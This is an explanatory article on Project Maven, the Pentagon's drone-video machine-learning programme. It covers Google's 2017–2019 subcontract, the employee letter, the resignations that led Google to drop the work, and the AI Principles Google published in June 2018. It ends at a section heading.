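# The 2018 Google employee revolt against Project Maven

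## Project Maven and Google's contract, April 2017 to February 2018

Project Maven is a US Department of Defense (Pentagon) programme that applies machine learning to military imagery. It began in April 2017 with drone video, and Google joined as a subcontractor that September. After Google's staff learned of the work in early 2018, thousands signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract and published AI Principles that ruled out weapons. It dropped that exclusion in February 2025, and since April 2026 an agreement has let the Pentagon use Google's AI on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Much of the 2018 dispute was about what the software did and how much the work was worth.

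### More video than analysts could watch

The Pentagon had spent tens of billions of dollars on drones and their cameras, but its tools for analysing the footage had not kept up. According to the defence analyst Gregory Allen (2017), a single drone produced many terabytes of data a day, and a team working around the clock could get through only a fraction of it. After a roadside bomb went off in Iraq, analysts could rewind the footage to see who had planted it and where they had come from. But they spent most of their time counting cars and people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or a slide, and nobody looked at most of what the drones recorded. Air Force Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan told an intelligence conference in 2017 that adding 1,000 analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

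Marine Corps Col. Drew Cukor, an intelligence officer who had served in Afghanistan, wanted software to do the work. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, describes the first demonstration. A colleague of Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense.

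On 26 April 2017 Work signed the programme's founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. The team's first task was to "augment or automate" the processing of video from small and medium-altitude drones, in support of the campaign against Islamic State (ISIS). Work wanted software that would detect objects, classify them and raise alerts, and that could be fitted into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. Other areas of defence intelligence would follow if the sprints went well. Shanahan became the director, and Cukor ran the project from day to day. At a July conference covered in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, Cukor said that the immediate focus was 38 classes of object. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times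 as much work. He added that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

Outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem in which lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would do little harm. Allen thought drone video qualified because the software would only count cars. But he also pointed out that the same video can help determine whether a person is taking part in hostilities, and therefore whether US forces may attack that person.

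### From video frame to air strike

The process starts with people marking what each still frame contains, such as a car or a building. Allen reported that Maven needed more than 150,000 labelled images for its first training sets and that the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. It needed so many because an object looks different from each height and angle, and at each image resolution. Google outsourced some of its labelling in October 2017, when it sent wide-area images to CrowdFlower, a company that splits such jobs into tiny tasks for online workers. An account executive there told The Intercept (2019) that the workers did not know they were working for Google or for the military.

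Engineers then train a neural network on the labelled frames. The network produces a label for each frame, and the training program compares it with the human label and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the network can classify new objects by their resemblance to those in the training set.

The trained detector marks each object it finds in new video and attaches a class name and a confidence score. The display hides detections that score below a threshold chosen by the operators. Early versions treated every frame separately, so a truck could be marked in one frame and unmarked in the next. Manson said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the marks flickered and distracted the operators.

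An analyst reviews the marks, rejects the wrong ones and combines the rest with other intelligence. The result may reach a commander who is deciding whether to strike. People familiar with the partly classified programme similarly said in the Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley* that the tags helped analysts narrow their focus on potential targets, but that the algorithms neither selected the targets nor ordered strikes.

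Google publicly defended its role by citing this division of labour between software and human reviewers. Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the Gizmodo article that broke the story on 6 March 2018, quoted a company spokesperson: "The technology flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only."

To test the first half of that sentence with invented numbers, suppose a batch of footage contains 1,000 vehicles and the detector has 90% recall and 80% precision. Recall is the share of real vehicles that the detector finds, so it finds 900 and misses 100. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The 900 correct flags are therefore 80% of the total, which is 900 ÷ 0.8 = 1,125, so 225 flags are false.

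An analyst who checks all 1,125 flags carefully can discard the 225 false ones. But no flag points to the 100 missed vehicles, so someone would have to watch the raw video to find them, which is the work Maven was meant to reduce. Lowering the detection threshold would reduce the number of missed vehicles but increase the number of false flags. If recall rose to 95% and precision fell to 60%, the detector would miss only 50 vehicles, but the analyst would have to check about 1,583 flags, about 633 of them false. The results also depend on how carefully the analyst checks. Kraus cites an officer who, using Maven's software in later years, approved its conclusions "in a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'"

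Even perfect human review can check only what the software has identified. An analyst can confirm that a mark surrounds a truck, but someone must still use that information to judge whether the truck belongs to ISIS or to a farmer, and whether anyone may lawfully fire on it. C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* (2018) notes that the same image analysis could help a patrol avoid an ambush or attack an enemy camp when few guards are on duty. "Human review" was a fair description of the design, but Google had little means of keeping its promise of "non-offensive uses only", because that depended on the customer's conduct. Google had built its software on TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning library, and C4ISRNET noted that the Pentagon could go on developing a trained algorithm as it chose. Maven's founders did not share the non-offensive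 limit either. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, a book excerpt, Manson writes that Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to target people and objects with AI's help.

The first detectors used in the field were much worse than the one in the invented example. Allen reported that they reached analysts in early December 2017, supported real drone missions against ISIS and won strong praise. The Pentagon said only that the location was in the Middle East. Manson reports that the first deployment was in Somalia, which the team chose partly because a failure there would upset few people. The operators found the software useless and disconnected it. They later returned to it with a contractor's help, and during one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even then, more than half of the detections were wrong. In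 the invented example, precision that low would mean more than 900 false flags in addition to the 900 correct ones. Manson's account seems more reliable because she drew on hundreds of interviews, including a year of weekly conversations with Cukor, whereas Allen wrote within weeks of the launch.

### How Google got the work

Google was Cukor's first choice. He could not get a reply from DeepMind, the company's London AI laboratory, Manson told Hendrix. Google Brain, another research group, showed no interest. He ended up with Google Cloud, the division that sells computing and AI services to organisations, which was looking for customers. Google already had a link to the programme through Eric Schmidt, who was executive chairman of its parent company, Alphabet, until early 2018 and also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. Board members played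 an "advisory role" on Maven, according to minutes that Conger and Cameron quoted.

Google won the contract in September 2017. It was to run for 18 months, until March 2019, according to The Intercept (2018). Google was a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a technology contractor in Northern Virginia, rather than contracting directly with the Pentagon, as The Intercept first reported in *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018). Subcontracting is common in federal procurement, so on its own it would be weak evidence of a wish to hide Google's role.

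A chain of staff emails from that month, which reporters obtained the following spring, is better evidence. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, as saying that the terms required both sides to consent to press releases and that the Defense Department would "not say anything about Google without our approval".

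Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, worried about how the news would be received and advised avoiding any mention of AI, The New York Times reported in May 2018. "This is red meat to the media to find all ways to damage Google," she wrote. She feared a story that Google was secretly building AI weapons, and she wanted to protect the "Humanistic AI" theme that she and Diane Greene, the chief executive of Google Cloud, had been preparing. The passages that The Intercept printed are about the company's image, not whether it should take the work. Black warned that Google's part "will eventually get out", perhaps through a freedom-of-information request. She favoured disclosure and asked whether it would be better to release the news on the company's own terms, but Google made no announcement.

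In October 2017 Shanahan visited a Google laboratory and met 50 members of the team. On 27 October a group from Google Cloud went to Beale Air Force Base to meet the Air Force analysts who would start testing the product in June 2018. Because that testing was so far off, other contractors probably built the software that failed in Somalia in December 2017.

Google was also building more than a detector. Cukor hoped for what Manson called "a kind of Google Earth for war", a map display that would combine the detections with other intelligence. Leaked documents described a user who could "click on a building and see everything associated with it", including people and vehicles. Quartz's *Google reportedly pitched the US Pentagon a Google-Earth-like AI surveillance tool*, a summary of Gizmodo's reporting, adds that the tool was to monitor vehicles, people and large crowds across a whole city.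 Google described the work far more modestly in public. Its spokesperson said it was supplying open-source TensorFlow tools for recognising objects in unclassified data. Greene's example, in a May 2018 report carried by Data Center Knowledge, was scanning drone footage for landmines: "Saving lives kind of things." These descriptions may well have fit part of the work, but they left out the city-wide tool.

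### What the contract was worth

Four figures circulated in 2018, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $9 million | The contract, which was "only" this large | Greene, speaking to staff after the news broke |
| $15 million | Google's share over 18 months | Black's email, September 2017 |
| $25–30 million | The whole deal, including the money that did not go to Google | The same email |
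| $250 million a year | Budgeted spending as the programme grew | The same email; The Intercept reported it as expected Google revenue |

The first two figures may be closer than they look. Fifteen million dollars over 18 months is $10 million a year, so Greene could have meant an annual sum, though that is a guess.

Black wrote, "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year." The Intercept took her to mean that Google expected its own revenue to climb from $15 million to $250 million a year. Her words better fit the Pentagon's spending on the programme, which Google would have had to share with other contractors. Other budget figures support this reading. Allen put Maven's total cost in 2017 at about $70 million, and for fiscal 2021, long after Google had left, the Pentagon requested $250 million for the entire programme. Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial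 military AI contract* (2018), which drew on Gizmodo's account of the emails, also treated the $250 million as a possible budget. Greene's figure still understated what Google stood to earn, since the company expected at least $15 million and hoped for more as the programme grew.

Maven appealed to Google largely because of the work that might follow it. Black described the programme as "directly related" to a memo of 13 September 2017 about moving the Defense Department to the cloud. The Intercept connected the memo with the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, which the Pentagon had announced the day before and opened for bids in 2018. Amazon and Microsoft already sold cloud services designed to hold secret government data, and Google had no equivalent.

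That explains why Black was so pleased that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's cloud security certification, which she called "priceless". She did not name the certification. The Next Web (2018) noted that Google announced an authorisation under FedRAMP, the federal scheme that vets cloud services for government use, in March 2018, but could not confirm that she meant this one.

### Google's workplace before the protest

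Google had long told its staff that it held itself to a higher standard than other companies. According to AI News, "Don't be evil" was in the preface to its code of conduct until April 2018. The phrase remained in the code's last sentence, which also urges employees to speak up about anything they think "isn't right". Staff had unusual ways to do so. They could read about and criticise other teams' work on internal mailing lists and message boards, and question top executives directly at a weekly all-staff meeting. Some staff were already uneasy about the use of AI in war. Jeff Dean, the company's AI chief, had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015.

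Most Google employees heard nothing about Maven for about five months. Around the end of February 2018, information about the project appeared on an internal mailing list, and within days employees across the company were arguing about it.

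## The employees' letter and resignations, February to May 2018

A few employees had been objecting since the previous autumn. Laura Nolan, a software engineer in Dublin whose team looked after part of Google's cloud infrastructure, told the Internet Health Report (2022) that in late 2017 a technical lead in San Francisco said a very big project was coming and her team would have to take part. The job was to build "air-gapped" data centres, whose physically isolated servers could process classified information. Nolan asked why Google wanted something so complex and expensive, and he answered that it was for "this thing, Project Maven". Google said publicly that the work used unclassified data. That may have been true of the pilot, but unclassified footage would hardly have needed an air gap, so the company was probably preparing for later classified work.

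Early in 2018 nine prominent engineers in the cloud group refused to build the air gap. Bloomberg broke the story that June, and GeekWire explained that most cloud services can run different customers' programs on the same server, which military customers consider too risky. Google had only a "Moderate" security rating from FedRAMP, the federal vetting scheme. Amazon and Microsoft had products rated "High", which gave them access to more contracts, according to Engadget's *Google staff reportedly refused to work on government security tool* (2018). The engineers, who became known as the "Group of Nine", worried that the tool might help the government wage war. Bloomberg's sources said their refusal helped spur the protests against Maven. The engineers had considerable leverage for such a small group because they were withholding their own work on a feature Google needed for classified contracts.

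Others tried official channels, according to one of the campaign's organisers, who spoke to the writer Ben Tarnoff under the pseudonym Kim. By January 2018, Kim said, at least a dozen teams knew about Maven. Objectors from the cloud division, Google Brain, DeepMind and elsewhere complained to Greene and to the human resources and ethics compliance teams, which dismissed their complaints. The objectors then described the project on Google's internal social network. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, also drew attention to it in an internal blog post, according to the AI Now Institute's excerpt from *The Great Google Revolt*.

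By the end of February the news had reached an internal mailing list, and Gizmodo made it public on 6 March. Conger and Cameron reported that some staff were outraged, while others thought the project raised important ethical questions about machine learning. Greene replied on the internal network that Maven was strictly non-offensive, and many employees challenged her in the comments.

### What the letter argued

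The people behind the post helped put together an open letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Nolan credits Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research group, with writing it. The New York Times published the letter in April, and Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reprints it in full. The letter opens, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war", and demands that Google cancel Maven immediately and draft, publicise and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology".

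The signatories described Google's product as "a customized AI surveillance engine" that would detect vehicles and other objects in drone imagery, track their movements and give the results to the Pentagon. The word "customized" contradicted Google's statements about open-source tools, and the leaked plans for a city-wide map display suggest the signatories were right.

Greene had told staff that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" and would not launch weapons. The signatories replied that this eliminated only "a narrow set of direct applications", because Google was building the technology for the military, which could easily use it to assist in those same tasks once it had the software. If Nolan is right about who wrote the letter, this was Whittaker's answer to Greene. It was a good answer, because Greene had described what the software itself would do, whereas the employees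 were worried about the operations it would support.

Much of the rest of the letter was about business. The signatories predicted that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent". They argued that the public already feared biased and weaponised AI, that Google was struggling to keep its trust, and that the contract would put the company in the same class as Palantir, Raytheon and General Dynamics, all established military suppliers. Microsoft and Amazon were doing similar work, but the signatories said this did not reduce the risk to Google, because its history, its "Don't be evil" motto and its direct reach into billions of lives set it apart. They may have chosen these arguments to persuade a chief executive, but employees believed them too. Members of Google's own AI team told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Data Center Knowledge, that they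 feared for recruitment and for the company's relations with consumers.

The letter's moral argument took up only a few lines: "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." The signatories had in mind a case where Google knew the customer and the purpose, and was helping with military surveillance that could have "potentially lethal outcomes". Without some such limit, the principle would make Google answerable for everything anyone does with TensorFlow, which is free to download.

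The second demand was harder to apply because the letter did not define "warfare technology". Jeff Dean, Google's AI chief, thought it was fine to provide the military with Gmail, which has AI features, but said other cases were more complex and lay along "a continuum". Cloud computing was one of the difficult cases. John Gibson, a senior Pentagon official, had said in March that the JEDI cloud contract was partly meant to "increase lethality and readiness". On a broad reading, the employees were therefore also asking Google to give up JEDI, which was worth far more than Maven.

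### Who signed, and when

The letter gathered only about a hundred signatures on its first night, by Kim's account, but passed a thousand within 24 hours. That same day in March, Google held its weekly all-staff meeting. A woman told the executives that she had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work, and asked what voice employees had besides the question session. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, answered that being able to ask the question was itself a voice, and that very few companies would allow it. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), an article based on interviews with 32 current and former employees, gives a similar account. Kim thought Brin was right about other companies but said the remark struck almost everyone who heard it as out of touch. Another 500 or 600 people signed that day, and about a thousand more the next.

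On 4 April The New York Times reported that more than 3,100 employees had signed, including dozens of senior engineers. The story also ran in The Irish Times as *Google employees make stand against US drone programme*. A Google spokesman said that most had signed before the company had a chance to explain the situation. But if Kim is right that only about a thousand people had signed before Greene defended the contract at the March meeting, roughly two-thirds of the 3,100 signed afterwards. Kim was an organiser recalling round numbers, though, and the spokesman may have meant a later explanation.

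Google had more than 70,000 employees, so 3,100 signatures came to about 4% of the staff. By mid-May the total was nearly 4,000, or about 6%. Kowitt puts the eventual total at nearly 5,000, which would be about 7%. An employee told Bloomberg that the petition was one of the largest in the company's history.

The other 93% or more did not necessarily support the contract. Several employees would discuss the letter with The New York Times only anonymously because they feared retaliation, and others may have shared that fear or had no strong view. But Nolan recalled that some ordinary employees and many senior executives did support the contract, and that the leadership presented Maven as a way of supporting US troops. Kim also mentioned colleagues who did not want Google to cancel it. None of these accounts gives the number of supporters.

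The signatories were also important to Google out of proportion to their number. The New York Times thought that unease among a small fraction of the workforce might not hold back Google's growth, but that companies were competing intensely for a limited supply of AI researchers. Losing even a few researchers, or putting off candidates, could harm the company.

### The April debates

The organisers kept up the pressure through several loosely connected groups. One submitted questions about Maven for every all-staff meeting and got colleagues to upvote them. Another made mocking memes every day on Google's internal meme generator. According to Kim, leadership began using the memes to measure how much staff were talking about the project.

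On 11 April Google held three sessions on Maven, for its American, European and Asian offices. Kim said that each consisted of an hour of small-group discussions followed by an hour of questions from the floor. An attendee told Gizmodo that the debates included speakers for and against the contract and stressed the difficulty of writing a policy on the ethical use of machine learning. Kim remembered the audience as overwhelmingly hostile. One woman who had worked at Google for 13 years said that, for the first time, she did not trust its leaders, and asked why they had not consulted employees beforehand.

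According to Fortune's summary of Defense One's *Google is Pursuing the Pentagon’s Giant Cloud Contract Quietly* (2018), Greene said that week that Google was drafting ethical principles and would not take on more work like Maven until it had them. She also said she regretted having signed the contract without them. In the same article, an unnamed senior defence official called Maven a "pathfinder" that could lead to further Pentagon work for Google, which undid some of the good her concession might have done. Kim said that staff had heard Maven was a small, one-off contract, and that the discovery of its link to JEDI and then the leaked figures damaged the leadership as much as anything the organisers did.

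### The company's defences and the replies

Google still said its part of Maven was "specifically scoped to be for non-offensive purposes", but it would not release the contract language. The Pentagon said it could not release it either, because Google was a subcontractor. Employees therefore had no way to check the claim, though they knew that the Pentagon's own publications described Maven as supporting counterterrorism operations.

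The company also pointed out that the software was open source and available to any cloud customer. This was awkward for the protesters, as Gizmodo noted, because the military could keep using the software even if Google took no money and gave no help. But it also raises the question of why the Pentagon needed a contract. In the *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), academics answered that Google was supplying "engineering expertise and assistance" as well as the open-source technology. If Google left Maven, the Pentagon would lose that expertise but could still use the code.

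Google said that the technology was "intended to save lives". This is plausible, since software that identifies people and objects more accurately could help the military avoid killing civilians by mistake. The academics replied that accuracy was not the main problem. In signature strikes, US forces attacked people because long-range surveillance suggested that they were probably militants, without evidence of particular acts. The academics also objected to counting all adult men in an area as militants. Detecting a man more accurately would not change a rule that counts him as a militant. Better detection could still prevent other mistakes, such as failing to notice a bystander, so the academics' reply weakens Google's argument without refuting it.

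Executives also argued that a less scrupulous rival would do the work if Google refused. An employee who heard them say this told Bloomberg the argument was "terrible". Kim answered that a refusal at one company makes it easier for workers elsewhere to refuse too. There was little evidence for this in spring 2018, when Amazon was advertising its image-recognition work for the Defense Department and Microsoft was promoting its cloud contracts for classified military data. The signatories' reply was easier to defend because it depended only on the harm to Google's reputation and the company's responsibility for what it built.

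The New York Times reported in May 2018 that Brin thought it better for the world's militaries to work with international companies such as Google than to rely solely on nationalistic defence contractors. Many of the protesters saw Google's international character as a reason not to do such work. Kim said that many supporters of the campaign came from parts of the world where the US military had been extremely destructive, and Kowitt found that appeals to "our" military did not always persuade a global workforce. Brin's argument would be stronger if Maven had given Google some say in how the Pentagon used its products, or had involved working with several countries' armed forces on equal terms.

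### Support from outside Google

The Tech Workers Coalition, a group of technology employees, launched a petition on 19 April that extended the employees' demand to Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. The coalition's *Tech should not be in the business of war* (2018) argues, in reply to the "non-offensive" defence, that the industry had repeatedly seen harmful results from technology designed with good intentions. It also argues that companies holding data on users across the globe should not build offensive technology "for one country's military". The petition was small, with 199 signatures by 30 April, as Eaves (2018) reported in *Tech workers revolt*, and 332 by 1 June.

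Lucy Suchman, Lilly Irani and Peter Asaro wrote the academics' letter, which had 1,179 signatures by 25 June. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Terry Winograd, who had supervised Google co-founder Larry Page at Stanford. They wanted Google to leave Maven, stay out of military technology, keep its users' personal data out of military operations and support a ban on autonomous weapons.

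The academics mainly feared that human review would erode. They expected that commanders who came to trust the software would be tempted to weaken or remove the checks on it, and they cited reports that the Pentagon planned to put image analysis on board drones, including armed ones. An officer later approved Maven's conclusions in rapid succession, which suggests that the worry about weaker checks was reasonable. Their claim that autonomous killing was "just a short step away" was less convincing, because a system that attacks without a human decision requires much more than object detection. They also said Google might combine its users' data with military surveillance, but they offered no evidence that it planned to.

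Kim believed that the letter gave the campaign credibility and put particular pressure on Fei-Fei Li, who was also a Stanford professor.

### The resignations

On 14 May Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven. Several of them spoke to the site, and sources described an internal document in which many had explained their decisions. These were the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision.

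Some of the employees who resigned objected to any use of AI in drone warfare, believing that people, not algorithms, should be responsible for such sensitive and potentially lethal work. Others were more troubled by how Google had handled the dispute. They said that executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less willing to listen, and one complained that the company should have dealt with the ethics before it signed the contract. Staff had expected an update on the promised policy within weeks, but none had appeared. Some of those resigning also cited Google's sponsorship of the Conservative Political Action Conference and its difficulties over diversity. One employee could no longer recommend Google to anyone in good faith, and asked, "then why am I still here?" The letter had warned about this kind of harm to recruitment.

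Later accounts often give a higher number. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that "dozens" had resigned in May, and Tarnoff also wrote "dozens" in the introduction to the interview with Kim, but neither gave a source. Gizmodo's "about a dozen" is the best estimate for mid-May because its reporters were in contact with the people who were leaving. The total may have grown afterwards, since employees kept their own list of departures and at least one more person left in June.

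That person was Nolan, who had raised her objections with almost every senior person she could reach. She was as concerned about surveillance as about air strikes. She said the planned map display would show a timeline of each household's contacts, and she pointed to a 2012 report that people living under drones in part of Pakistan were afraid to send their children to school or attend funerals. "It was such a betrayal," she told Kowitt, saying that Google presented itself as a cheerful organiser of information while "building several steps toward killer drones flying around". Her own work would have supported later stages of Maven. She stayed until Google published its AI Principles in June, and left because she thought they still allowed this kind of surveillance.

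## Google's exit from Maven and its AI Principles, from June 2018

On Friday 1 June 2018, Diane Greene told Google Cloud staff that the company would not seek another Maven contract. She was speaking at the division's weekly business update, which staff called the "Weather Report". Google would keep working under the existing contract until it expired in March 2019.

Greene blamed the decision on the backlash, which she said had been terrible for the company, according to the Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). She said Google would not take on Maven now, and had done so when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. In the remarks that reached the press, she did not concede that the work was wrong, but she roughly accepted the argument in the employees' letter that it would damage Google's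 brand and recruitment.

She also made no promise to refuse other military AI contracts, The Intercept reported. Weeks earlier, Google representatives had handed out pitch sheets at a special-operations trade conference in Tampa, according to Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018). Tyler Breisacher, an engineer who had left in April over Maven after more than six years at Google, told Business Insider that he was not celebrating yet. He wanted to see the details of the ethical principles Google had promised for the following week.

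### The AI Principles of 7 June 2018

Sundar Pichai published the principles on Google's blog and called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". He began with seven objectives for Google's AI: it should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards and be available for uses that accord with the principles. Most of these are too general to settle a hard case. Under the first, for example, Google would consider a broad range of social and economic factors and go ahead where it believed the benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks.

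The seventh objective has more bearing on military work because it deals with technology that people can use for good or ill. Pichai listed four factors that Google would take into account:

- the technology's primary purpose and likely use, including how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful use
- whether it is unique or generally available
- whether its use will have a significant impact
- whether Google is providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer or developing something custom-made

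He did not explain how much each factor would count, or what combination would make Google turn a customer away.

He then named four areas in which Google would not design or deploy AI:

1. "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm."
2. Weapons and other technology with a "principal purpose or implementation" that is "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".
3. Technology that collects or uses information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".
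4. Technology with a purpose that "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Pichai qualified the first of these, adding that Google would proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. In a PDF version, *AI Principles*, Google also warned that the list "may evolve".

Pichai said Google remained open to other military work, including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would actively look for more ways to help. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018), published the same day, Greene added productivity tools and other cloud services to the list. She also acknowledged that Google could not control everything customers did with its technology.

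### Would the principles have ruled out Maven?

Pichai did not mention Maven in the principles, so whether they would have ruled it out depends mainly on how one reads the weapons exclusion. The exclusion most naturally covers all weapons, plus any other technology that meets the test about purpose and injury. Kelleher applied the test to weapons as well, and objected that it was unclear which weapons had injury as their "principal purpose". Maven's software was not a weapon in the ordinary sense, so the exclusion would have covered it only if it met the test.

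The word "principal" allows technology with several uses, as long as injuring people is not the main one. "Purpose" presumably means what a product is for, and "implementation" how people use it in practice. If so, the exclusion could cover a product with a harmless purpose that is used mainly to injure people. "Facilitate" extends the exclusion to products that help someone else cause an injury, but "directly" limits this to help that is close to the injury, and Pichai did not say how close. Object detection falls somewhere between software that steers a missile, which would surely count, and a payroll system for the Air Force, which would not.

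There is a reasonable case that Maven would have passed. Google was providing what Greene called "low-res object identification", mainly to spare analysts from watching video. An analyst was supposed to check the detections, and a commander would decide on any strike. The detections could also help a patrol avoid an ambush. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, Maven's former director, said in Breaking Defense's *Google To Pentagon* (2019), "It is not a weapons project", and described it as an effort to analyse video from unarmed drones.

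The opposite argument rests on the word "implementation". According to The Intercept, the Pentagon had asked bidders for technology that would help analysts "to better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State". Breaking Defense qualified Shanahan's description, noting that the analysis could find targets for other forces to attack. Maven's founders had wanted to use AI for targeting from the start. Robert Work, who signed the founding memo, acknowledged that the data might help to kill people. "I fully agree that it might end up with us taking a shot," he said in Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018). If finding a person for an air strike does not "directly facilitate" injury, the phrase adds little to the ban on weapons.

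Google's 2018 work probably falls just outside the exclusion as worded, since most of the video would never lead to a strike and at least two human decisions came between a detection and an attack. Maven does worse on the four factors, because the Pentagon could easily adapt the detector to targeting and Google was customising its product for a programme that was meant to grow. Kowitt's *Google’s Diane Greene Says Tech Companies Need to Set Boundaries* (2018) reports that Greene suggested a stricter test at a dinner in late June. She said companies should consider the worst possible use of a technology "and say whether or not that's okay". The detector would have had trouble passing that test because it could help pick out people to kill.

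The planned city-wide map to monitor people and vehicles might also have fallen under the surveillance exclusion. But as Kelleher pointed out, Pichai did not specify which "internationally accepted norms" he meant. Google's executives could therefore have approved a project much like Maven and reasonably argued that it complied.

### What the employees asked for and what they got

The employees had asked Google to cancel Maven immediately. Greene answered that "Google Cloud honors its contracts", so Google kept working on the project for about ten more months. She addressed her post to customers and partners, who might well have worried about a supplier that dropped a client when its staff objected. The Pentagon had no complaint about the work. "We got all the way to the end of the contract," Shanahan said, "and we got products that we were very pleased with."

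Google's algorithms supported military operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and the Maven team kept using them afterwards while another company maintained them, according to Kraus. The team stopped using them only when Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended its Maven work.

The employees' second demand was a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Google adopted the narrower weapons exclusion, which covered only what Google itself designed or deployed, not what its contractors built. Google could still train soldiers, help to recruit them, protect their networks and sell them computing power, all of which an army needs to fight. The exclusion had some effect, since Google cited the principles when it withdrew from the JEDI competition that October, and it stayed in force until February 2025.

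The letter had also asked Google to enforce the policy but did not say who should check that it did. Google took on the checking itself, setting up internal review programmes, including a Responsible Innovation team, to assess legal and ethical concerns about its AI. The principles gave no outside body the power to inspect a contract or overrule a decision. Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, thought it unclear whether the principles could hold the company to account or keep it out of similar programmes. Some campaigners were more encouraged. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a ban on fully autonomous weapons, said that the campaign "welcomes Google's pledge".

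Google handed over its Maven work in March 2019. In an email obtained by The Intercept, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, confirmed that the company was not renewing its image-recognition contract and said an unnamed technology company would take over. The new company would run "some workloads" on Google's cloud, using only the basic computing service and none of Google's cloud AI products. Google's internal ethics review had approved the new company. Walker did not say which workloads he meant or how Google would be paid, and a spokesperson would only repeat what was in the email.

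This arrangement fits the principles fairly well, since rented computing power is a very general-purpose product that the Pentagon could easily have got elsewhere. It is harder to reconcile with the letter, whose signatories had written that Google could not outsource moral responsibility to third parties. Google had stopped doing the image recognition but was now renting machines to the company that took over the project. Employees had to trust Google's reviewers about how those machines were used, much as they had earlier had to trust its assurance that the contract was "non-offensive".

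### The Pentagon's criticism

At a Washington conference on 26 June 2018, Work, who had left the Pentagon in July 2017, said that Google's decision alarmed him. According to Breaking Defense, he called Maven "what we considered to be the absolutely least objectionable thing" the Pentagon could ask of Google. The employees worried that the data might help take lives, but Work said it might also save 500 Americans, 500 allies or 500 innocent civilians. He accused them of creating "an enormous moral hazard to themselves". Moral hazard normally means taking risks whose consequences fall on someone else, and Work's point was that soldiers and civilians might suffer for the employees' refusal.

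Other speakers at the conference doubted that such a calculation was possible. Heather Roff, a researcher at Cambridge University, said that counting "lives saved" obscured the technology's later effects, and that a multinational company helping the US defence industry might end up helping other countries too. Christina Monaco of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government, asked how anyone would count the lives saved by avoiding an action.

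Work's figure was hypothetical, but one member of the Maven team later made the argument about a real case. During the US withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, an American drone strike carried out without Maven's help killed ten Afghan civilians. Kraus reports that the team member wrote that the civilians would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Better detection might have prevented the deaths, but it is difficult to attribute the delay to the protest, because Google had finished its contract and the military had kept its algorithms until Apple stepped in.

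Work also complained that the employees "never talked to DOD", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Top Defense Official*. Most of them had known about the project for only a few weeks before signing, so they could hardly have done so by then. The engineers who worked on Maven did talk to the Pentagon. Shanahan told a podcast run by ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, that they were "world class" and "were not the ones protesting".

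Shanahan's criticism was mostly about secrecy. "We lost the narrative very quickly," he said in November 2019. He thought the government had been willing to talk and that Google's initial reluctance to discuss its role had led the public to misunderstand the project. The leaked emails partly support his view, though the Pentagon had agreed to say nothing about Google without the company's approval.

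#### The argument about China

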